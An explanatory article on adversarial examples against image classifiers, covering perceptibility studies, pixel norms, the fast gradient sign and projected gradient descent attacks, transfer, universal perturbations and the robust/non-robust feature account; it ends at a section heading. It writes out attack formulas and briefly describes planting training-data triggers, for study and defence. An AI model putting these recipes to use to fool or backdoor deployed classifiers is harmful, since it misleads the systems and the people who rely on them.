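# Imperceptible image features that change classifier predictions, and how they differ from what people see

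## What makes an image feature imperceptible?

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as "panda" or "pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from large collections of labelled pictures. Those rules can use any pattern that correlates with the labels, including patterns that a person does not notice or cannot interpret. Altering such a pattern can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person. This matters for security because attackers can exploit these patterns. It also bears on the scientific question of how far machine vision and human vision rely on the same information.

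A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three values, one each for red, green and blue, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels is therefore a list of 268,203 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. A *feature* is any property of the image that can be computed from its pixels as a single number. The average redness of a picture is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand scattered pixel values, even though that sum has no common name.

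The classifier's function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often tens of millions of them. The training program starts with arbitrary parameters, runs labelled images through the function and measures the error, called the loss, which is large when the correct class scores low. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times. The program adjusts the parameters only to lower the loss, so nothing in the procedure favours features that people can see.

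To find the right direction, the program computes a gradient, which is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and together they give the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The program can do the same for an image by holding the parameters fixed and computing the gradient of a class score. This gradient has one entry per pixel value and gives the combination of small adjustments to the image that would raise the score fastest. Attackers usually compute their changes this way.

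### Two meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers use "imperceptible" in two senses. In the first, it describes a *change* to an image that people cannot detect when they compare the original with the altered copy. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) writes this as a condition. Let d\*(x, x′) be how different two images x and x′ look to people. The change from x to x′ is imperceptible if d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*, where the threshold ε\* may differ from one image to the next. Nobody can compute d\*, so researchers use substitute measures.

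"Imperceptible" also describes information in an unaltered image that even experts cannot use to classify it. In the best-known case, classifiers can predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays, but radiologists cannot. Because there is no altered copy to compare with an original, imperceptibility here cannot be measured as a distance between images. People can see every pixel but have no way to read the pattern. Showing this requires giving experts the same task as the classifier and scoring both.

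Some patterns fit neither description, because people can see them but find no meaning in them. One example, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is an adversarial patch, a conspicuous block of pixels that changes a classifier's answer but not what the picture shows. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by distorting an image so heavily that a person would no longer recognise it, while the model keeps its original, correct answer. The distortion is meant to remove the features that people use, but the features behind the model's answer survive it. The paper covers handwritten digits, thumbnail photographs and full-sized photographs. Warning systems that rely on the model's confidence flagged none of the distorted images, because that confidence stayed high.

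### Three origins

A pattern added to a finished image is called a *perturbation*, and an image deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer is called an *adversarial example*. For instance, in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) computed a perturbation for a photograph of a panda that pushes a widely used classifier, Inception V3, towards the answer "gibbon".

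Patterns also occur naturally. A hospital's scanner may leave a faint processing trace in every image it makes, and if that hospital treats the sickest patients, the trace predicts disease. A *shortcut* is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the model is meant to judge. Shortcuts can also be visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) mentions the feeder that often hangs in photographs of hummingbirds but has no influence on the bird's species.

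Finally, someone with access to the training data can plant a pattern in it. For example, they might add the same faint texture, called a *trigger*, to a few hundred training photographs and label them all "cat". The trained classifier may then output "cat" whenever the texture appears and classify other images normally. Unlike adding a perturbation to fool an existing classifier, planting a trigger changes the classifier itself.

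### Measuring the size of a change

For added perturbations, researchers need a number that says how big a change is. They subtract the original image from the altered one, which leaves a list of differences δ, and summarise the list with a norm. Two norms dominate:

- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance, taken over all d pixel values.
- L∞ ("L-infinity"): ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the most that any single value moves.

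Two changes with the same L2 norm can have very different L∞ norms. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, turning one black pixel white gives a change with an L2 norm of about 442 and an L∞ norm of 255, the maximum possible. If a change with the same L2 norm is spread evenly over the whole image, each value changes by only about 1.1, which is then the L∞ norm.

The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change an experiment allows. It is usually an L∞ limit of 8/255, which means no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps, or 3.1% of the full range. A budget of 4/255 is 1.6% of the range, and 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, is 0.4%.

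Pixel norms are quick to compute and easy to enforce, which probably explains their popularity better than any evidence about human vision does. Sen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, all with more than 100 citations. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

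### Why a norm is a poor guide to visibility

A norm gives every pixel the same weight and ignores how the changes are arranged. Human vision depends heavily on arrangement.

The contrast a pattern needs before people can detect it varies with its *spatial frequency*, or how finely the brightness varies across the image. Vision scientists measure this in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field (a thumb at arm's length covers roughly two degrees). Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, put the peak of human sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree. Below the peak, interactions between neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress gradual changes in brightness across the image, which helps people discount uneven lighting. Above it, the eye's optics blur fine detail.

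Cai and colleagues assume that a typical modern monitor has 60 pixels per degree. At that resolution, people are most sensitive to stripe patterns that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. They are much less sensitive to stripes one pixel wide, which have a frequency of 30 cycles per degree. If both patterns have the same amplitude, they have the same L2 and L∞ norms, yet the wider stripes are much easier to see. When the viewer moves closer to the screen, both patterns' frequencies in cycles per degree fall, but their norms stay the same.

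Even the smallest perturbation budget does not guarantee that a change will be invisible. Cai and colleagues had to give their networks fractional pixel values because the rounding steps in ordinary 8-bit images are often larger than the differences people can detect. A well-placed pattern that changes pixel values by a single step may therefore be visible on a plain background. The same experiments suggest that faint changes can mislead a classifier even if it is not generally more sensitive than people to low contrast. The 45 image encoders in the study tended to respond less than people to low contrast, and none of those plotted against the human sensitivity curve followed it.

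The visibility of a change also depends on what surrounds it. Texture hides changes, an effect called contrast masking, so a ripple that disappears in fur or gravel stands out against clear sky. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) criticises norm limits for ignoring this effect and replaces them with a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates the smallest change a viewer could perceive at each pixel. The map permits larger changes where the image is busy, and larger changes in blue than in red or green, to which the eye is more sensitive. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) also accounts for brightness, since people notice perturbations less in very dark or very bright areas than in mid-tones. An attacker who follows such a map can make changes that have a large norm but are hard to see.

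Geometric changes produce the most extreme mismatches between the norm of a change and how visible it is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that turning or shifting a photograph very slightly is almost undetectable but has a huge norm, because it moves nearly every edge onto new pixels. Erasing a few important edges can transform what people see, even though the norm of the change is small.

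Sen and colleagues tested the idea of a norm threshold. If a norm matched perception, all barely noticeable changes to a given picture should have the same size in that norm. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice a difference. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation, and 42 of the 68 people recruited passed the attention checks. The sizes differed in both norms tested, L2 and L∞. On the macaw, a perturbation computed to mislead a classifier became noticeable at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, whereas a change to every value in the image had to reach about 4,402. For L∞, people looking at the cat needed a shift of 35 steps to notice a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, but only 12 steps to notice a square of 101 by 101 pixels.

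One comparison in the study rules out every p-norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. The experimenters changed exactly 288 red values in the cat photograph, all by the same amount a. The p-norm of that change is a × 288^(1/p), regardless of where the 288 values lie. But the change became noticeable at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered at random, compared with 37 when they were placed around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can account for that gap, which arises because people look at eyes.

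### How visible are norm-bounded changes?

Experiments are needed to tell whether people notice the perturbations in common use. Laidlaw and colleagues ran one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, and then said whether the two images were the same or different. Some pairs were identical, as a check on guessing, and participants called 4.1% of those "different". In the other pairs, one image was a natural photograph and the other an adversarial version of it. The study gathered about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The table gives the share of pairs that participants called "different" for four of the attacks.

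| Kind of change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget of 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 budget of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Slight bending of the image | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

At 2/255, people did little better than on identical pairs. At 8/255, the usual budget, they spotted a difference in well over a third of cases after seeing each image once, for one second. The attacks in this study targeted classifiers trained to resist them, so the percentages may not apply exactly to perturbations made for ordinary classifiers.

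Redgrave and Czajka set a different task and got a higher figure. Their 330 participants saw examples of clean and perturbed images, then judged photographs of birds one at a time, without the original alongside. Each person judged 50 pictures, made up of ten photographs in a clean version and at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The success rate was above 80% at 8/255 and above half at 4/255, but poor at the two smallest budgets. Since four pictures in five were perturbed, a habit of answering "perturbed" would have raised scores. But it would have raised them equally at 1/255, where people mostly missed the change, so it cannot explain the result at 8/255. Practice probably explains part of the difference from the Mechanical Turk study, because these participants had been shown what to look for.

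Both experiments suggest that a budget of 8/255 is too large to call imperceptible without qualification. But the phenomenon does not depend on budgets that large, because weaker perturbations can be enough to fool an unprotected classifier. Redgrave and Czajka tested an ordinary network that named the bird species correctly in 73.7% of clean photographs, but in only 0.15% under attack at 1/255. A comparable network was somewhat less vulnerable on the 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, with 39% correct at 1/255 and 6% at 2/255.

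Some attacks, such as those that recolour a wall, don't limit the norm of the change, so their imperceptibility has to be tested on human viewers. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) propose a definition for these attacks that needs no side-by-side comparison. People rate how modified each image looks, and an attack counts as imperceptible if the average rating for its images differs from the average for real images by no more than a set tolerance. The researchers tested six published attacks on 346 people, whom they screened for colour blindness because most of these attacks work through colour, and none of the six met the definition.

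### Distances modelled on perception

Better stand-ins for d\* compare structure instead of single pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network as a measuring instrument. One feeds both images through a network already trained to classify photographs, records the activations, meaning the intermediate numbers it computes at several layers, rescales them so that no layer dominates, and strings them together into one long list φ(x). The distance is then

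d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

an L2 norm again, but over the network's intermediate numbers and not over pixels.

In the Mechanical Turk study, an attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of its image pairs that people called different, when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early and fairly simple classifier. Even an untrained network with random parameters did better than pixel L2. But averaging over many images makes this a lenient test. Laidlaw and colleagues also designed two attacks that work within a fixed LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed one attack in 9% of pairs and the other in 27%.

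Sen and colleagues were more critical of both approaches. They found that neither SSIM nor a distance taken from a deep network stayed constant across barely noticeable changes, and that a plain pixel norm with p = 3 came closer than either. Their network distance, unlike LPIPS, used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, and the study computed its adversarial perturbations to mislead that same network. Barely noticeable adversarial changes to the macaw image had a median distance of 13.6 on this measure, against 1.8 for scattered red dots that were just as hard to see. A network is unreliable for measuring perturbations designed to disturb it, which is a reason to measure with a different network from the one under attack.

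*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports LPIPS distances of 0.09 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It does not call these perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance shows that the measured distortion is small but doesn't establish whether a viewer would notice it.

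## How can a change too small to see reverse a prediction?

A perturbation computed to fool a classifier can be much weaker than the random noise needed to disrupt it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet a classifier still named 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular classifier typically changed a pixel by only about 0.06, and they reduced its accuracy to 0%.

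### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues set up the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the task is to find the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier gives x + r the label l and every pixel value stays in range. An exact answer is usually out of reach, so they used a standard optimisation program to minimise

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

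The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the classifier's score for l rises. They adjusted the constant c, which sets the balance between the two terms, to find a small change that still produced the label l. They found one for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled all the photographs in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after an average change of 0.0065 of the brightness range, which is less than two steps out of 255.

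"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggests that adversarial images occupy tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. That would explain why a test set almost never contains an adversarial image even though one lies close to every test image.

Researchers already knew that simpler classifiers were easy to fool. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get spam past a linear filter. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. The attack program computes the gradient of the classifier's score, moves the input a small step against it, and pulls the input back whenever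 the total change exceeds a limit. In one demonstration, it altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it 7, although the result looked only faintly like a 7. The method did not require the change to be invisible, but Szegedy and colleagues found that, for photographs, the necessary change could be too small to see.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a classifier that only adds up its inputs is vulnerable to changes too small to see, if it has enough inputs. They rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

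A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the products to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Changing each xᵢ by δᵢ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the score rises most when pixel values with positive weights increase by ε and those with negative weights decrease by ε. Every product wᵢδᵢ is then positive, and the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

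Consider a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each value moves by a single step of 1/255. If every move matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each move, about half the products are positive and half negative, so they almost cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

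√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The matched and coin-toss patterns both move every value by exactly one step, so they have the same L2 and L∞ norms, but their effects differ by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the matched pattern's shift of 5.9 can take a class from 5% to 95%. The coin-toss pattern's typical shift of 0.015 moves it from 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing with random noise would almost never reveal the weakness, because a coin-toss pattern as harmful as the matched one would lie 388 standard deviations from the average.

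If only 60% of the moves match their weights and the other 40% oppose them, the score still shifts by a fifth of 5.9, or about 1.2. That is nearly 80 times the typical random shift, so an attacker who can only estimate the weights can still change the score substantially.

The matched shift also grows with the number of pixels. With the same weights and step, a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, allows a matched shift of only 0.12. Classifiers with more inputs may have smaller weights, which would offset some of this growth. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, the matched shift grows in proportion to √n.

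Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% when every pixel moved by 0.25 in the direction worst for the classifier. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white.

### The gradient-sign method and its repeated form

A neural network has no single list of weights from pixels to score, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a given image, however, its loss is roughly linear, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image can stand in for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

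x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. After a single gradient calculation, every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget for a linear classifier with two classes, and an approximation of it for a network.

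The approximation was good enough to fool the networks of the time. On MNIST, with the same budget of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues then tested whether training similar networks on digits with random noise added would protect them, but these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits altered by the gradient-sign method.

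The gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can follow a direction that stops being the best partway along. The repeated form of the attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

Here k counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is a projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed set with the nearest image inside it. Under an L∞ budget, the projection only clips pixel values. A value that has moved more than ε from its original is set to that limit, and a value outside the valid range is set to the nearest end of the range. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a value can reach its limit in four steps, and later steps can still move it back toward the original if the sign of its gradient entry changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial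 Attacks* (2017) uses adversarial training, a defence that puts images perturbed to raise the loss into the training data.

Both formulas are *untargeted*, since any wrong answer counts as success. A *targeted* attack aims for a chosen label t by lowering the loss for t:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t)) ).

The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks matters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that an untargeted attack there may only change a label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute. To produce larger mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) uses an attack that targets the class the network rates least likely.

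Repeated attacks were much more effective than one-step attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). On ImageNet, the one-step untargeted attack produced error rates of 63% to 69%, with limits of 2 to 32 levels out of 255 on the change to each pixel value. The repeated attack, which pushed images toward the class the model rated least likely, caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases. Raising the limit sixteenfold hardly helped the one-step attack, so the direction of its step seems to have limited it more than the size.

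### How linear are real networks?

The success of attacks that take repeated steps is evidence against a strictly linear explanation. If a network's loss were exactly linear around an image, one gradient-sign step would already be the worst possible change, and further steps would add nothing.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise of linearity directly. In many networks, the output is exactly linear within each region of image space and changes slope at the region's border. Under the strict theory, an image and its gradient-sign counterpart should lie in the same region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the output was less linear along the line between them than along lines in random directions.

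That result rules out the strict theory but not a looser one, because the number of borders crossed does not show how sharply the slope changes at each. An input could cross many borders while the network still responds roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Goodfellow and colleagues had some evidence for this. They gradually strengthened the gradient-sign perturbation of one digit and plotted the network's class scores. The scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of strengths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur only in tiny scattered pockets.

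Summing many aligned changes therefore still explains well why gradient-based perturbations work so much better than noise. It explains less well why such small perturbations are enough, or why the same perturbation often works on different networks and images.

### Perturbations shared between networks and images

*Transfer* is the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to mislead another. Szegedy and colleagues tested it by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and training networks on each. Perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, computed for a network trained on the first half, gave a network trained on the second half an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same strength. Amplifying the perturbations to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The amplified perturbations gave an error rate of 98% on a network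 with different layer sizes that was also trained on the first half. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar weights.

An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a substitute classifier. Biggio and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, training their substitutes on only 100 files labelled by the real detector. Attacks computed on the substitutes evaded the real detector almost as often as attacks computed with full knowledge of it.

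A single perturbation can also change the predictions for most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one pattern v, within a fixed size limit, that changes a network's label for as many photographs as possible. Their program starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever adding v leaves a photograph's label unchanged, the program computes the smallest extra change that would flip the label, adds it to v and projects v back within the size limit. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of enough photographs.

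Patterns computed from 10,000 training photographs, which shifted each color value by at most 10 steps out of 255, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they targeted. Even a pattern computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels. A pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the other five. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these patterns "quasi-imperceptible", but they did not test that on viewers. In the Mechanical Turk experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, people often noticed changes of 8 steps.

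The study covers universal, random and individually fitted perturbations. Their sizes are given here as L2 norms for pixel values from 0 to 255, and an average photograph has a norm of about 50,000. A universal pattern with a norm of 2,000 changed 85% of the labels given by one network, CaffeNet, whereas random patterns of the same norm changed 10%. For most images, a random pattern would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label. The study calculates this figure by multiplying the norm of the smallest individually fitted perturbation by the square root of the number of pixel values, so the fitted perturbation has a norm of only about 50. The same square-root factor separates matched from random moves in the linear example.

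Universal patterns work because the directions that change the labels of different images overlap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, for each of many photographs, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, where the network's label switches. A small number of dimensions captured most of the directions of these changes, whereas unrelated directions would be spread evenly over all the dimensions of image space. A random pattern built only from the 100 most important directions changed 38% of the labels on new images, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random pattern.

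### The images a network assigns to a class

All these attacks start from a real photograph, but networks also assign labels to images that show nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 93.4% of the noise images, the network gave some class a probability above one half, and its average confidence on those images was 84.4%. It labelled about half of them frogs. The region of image space that a network assigns to a class may therefore be far larger than photographs of that class suggest.

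Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March 2026, study that region. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class c as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

{ x ∈ [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }.

D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x, and p₀ is 0.9 in most of the experiments. Sampling starts from an image of random noise and follows the gradient that raises the probability of the class. Each step ends by clipping pixel values to the valid range, and sampling stops once the probability passes p₀. No perturbation budget limits how much the image can change.

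They then ask how many independent directions a large collection of these samples varies in. Their main measure is the *participation ratio*. One computes the variance of the samples along each of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If these variances are λ₁ to λ_D, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, this comes to exactly k. If one direction dominates, it falls towards 1.

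The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional set, the two distances are almost equal. The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first on a flat surface, but only 3.5% further in 20 dimensions. The measure underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

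The table shows the participation ratios for networks without special protection against attack, next to those of real photographs.

| Network | Pixel values | Network's set for a class | Photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, with small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
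| CLIP, with full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

By the neighbour measure, the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's sets have at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction has ten distinguishable positions, a 20-dimensional set has 10²⁰ combinations of positions and a 3,060-dimensional set has 10³⁰⁶⁰.

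CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. It converts both into lists of numbers and scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction, where 1 is a perfect match. For CLIP, the set contains all images that score at least 0.6 against a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against vague captions, and noise scores about 0.25. As a control, the researchers used a caption of random letters. Its set had as many dimensions as the sets for meaningful captions, and samples from both kinds of set looked like noise. The high dimension must therefore be a property of CLIP itself, not a result of the variety of real bedrooms.

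Each sample starts as random noise, in which every pixel value varies independently and equally. Such noise has the maximum participation ratio, which equals the number of pixel values. A ratio near the maximum therefore shows that the network became confident without the noise losing its variety, but not that the samples evenly represent the whole set of images the network accepts. The human figure of 10 or 20 directions comes only from photographs in a dataset. People would also recognise a cat in drawings and grainy pictures, so the full set of images they accept probably varies in more directions than that.

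This account is compatible with the linear one. In a linear classifier, the images that score above a threshold are constrained only along the direction of the weights and can vary freely in all other directions.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. Its centre and a test image x are random points in the unit cube. The expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is approximately

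(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its half-widths. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring. In each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid does not extend into, nothing can reduce that difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions together, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

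For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. An ellipsoid of very few dimensions has an expected squared distance of about 500, close to the 512 between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with half-widths drawn between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues give about 50. The formula gives about 11 for the same half-widths because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and leaves out the extra distance along its short axes. With either figure, the distance falls steeply as the ellipsoid's dimension rises.

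The toy model explains adversarial examples less completely. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a squared length of about 3, which is too small to cover even the smaller of these distances. The formula also shows that a set must be wide as well as high-dimensional to lie near every image. If d equals D but R is close to zero, the squared distance is again 512.

### The test on 18 networks

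If high dimension causes the vulnerability, networks that resist attacks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack. The attack budget was 8/255.

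Both predictions held. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, and a smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

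The samples also changed. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from sets with participation ratios between 80 and 140. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

These results establish a correlation, but Salvatore and colleagues present excess dimension as the fundamental origin of adversarial examples. The experiment cannot show that, because nobody varied the dimension independently. Most robust networks are robust because of adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within the budget around each training image. That training pushes the sets of other classes away from the image, and may lower their dimension as a by-product. The confidence threshold may also contribute to the correlation.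 Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on photographs, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on those they classify correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore selects more extreme images in a robust network than in a standard one.

One of the 18 networks also limits the claim that robustness requires low dimension. It had 43% robust accuracy even though the participation ratios of its sets ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can gain considerable robustness while its sets remain very high-dimensional. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so testing the causal claim directly would require training networks that way and checking whether robust accuracy rises.

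## Are the hidden patterns real signals or faults of the model?

The linear and geometric accounts explain how a tiny change can carry an image into another class, but not what the change consists of. A perturbation that turns "cat" into "deer" may exploit a quirk of one trained network, which better training could remove. Or it may add patterns that are more common in photographs of deer than in photographs of cats, which would be evidence about the label even though people can't see them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard attacks often add such evidence, and they designed an experiment to show it.

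### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Each feature f is rescaled so that its values f(x) over all images x have mean 0 and variance 1. E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is a perturbation within the budget.

- A feature is *useful* if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. It then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
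- A feature is *robustly useful* if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. Here an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image, and the feature still points to the right class on average.
- A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but the worst perturbations destroy or reverse its link to the label.

Ordinary training favors features that predict the label, even if they are easy to change. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and an image supplies 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a variance of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label for about 99.9% of images. If an attacker shifts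 every feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of the average becomes −0.03 times the label, and its sign is correct for only about 0.1% of images.

Suppose the images also have one visible feature that equals the label in 95% of images and its opposite in the rest. The most accurate classifier adds up the log-odds from each feature. The visible feature contributes only ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, while the weak features together typically contribute 2 × 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 18. The attack's shift of 0.06 hardly affects the visible feature but changes the weak features' contribution to −18. The classifier then gives the wrong answer, although the visible feature still indicates the right one.

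A single feature can be just as fragile if it varies very little. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes of images that are normally distributed with opposite means and the same covariance. When the directions are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. If one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001, their weights are 1 and 100. The second direction alone is enough to classify 99.9% of images correctly, but a shift of 0.2 along it reverses nearly all the answers.

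In a slightly simplified version of this problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against small L2 perturbations has the same effect as replacing each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weight of the narrow direction drops from 100 to about 0.9, while that of the broad direction drops only from 1 to 0.84. The classifier becomes harder to fool because it gives up most of its best evidence.

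### Training on images that look mislabelled

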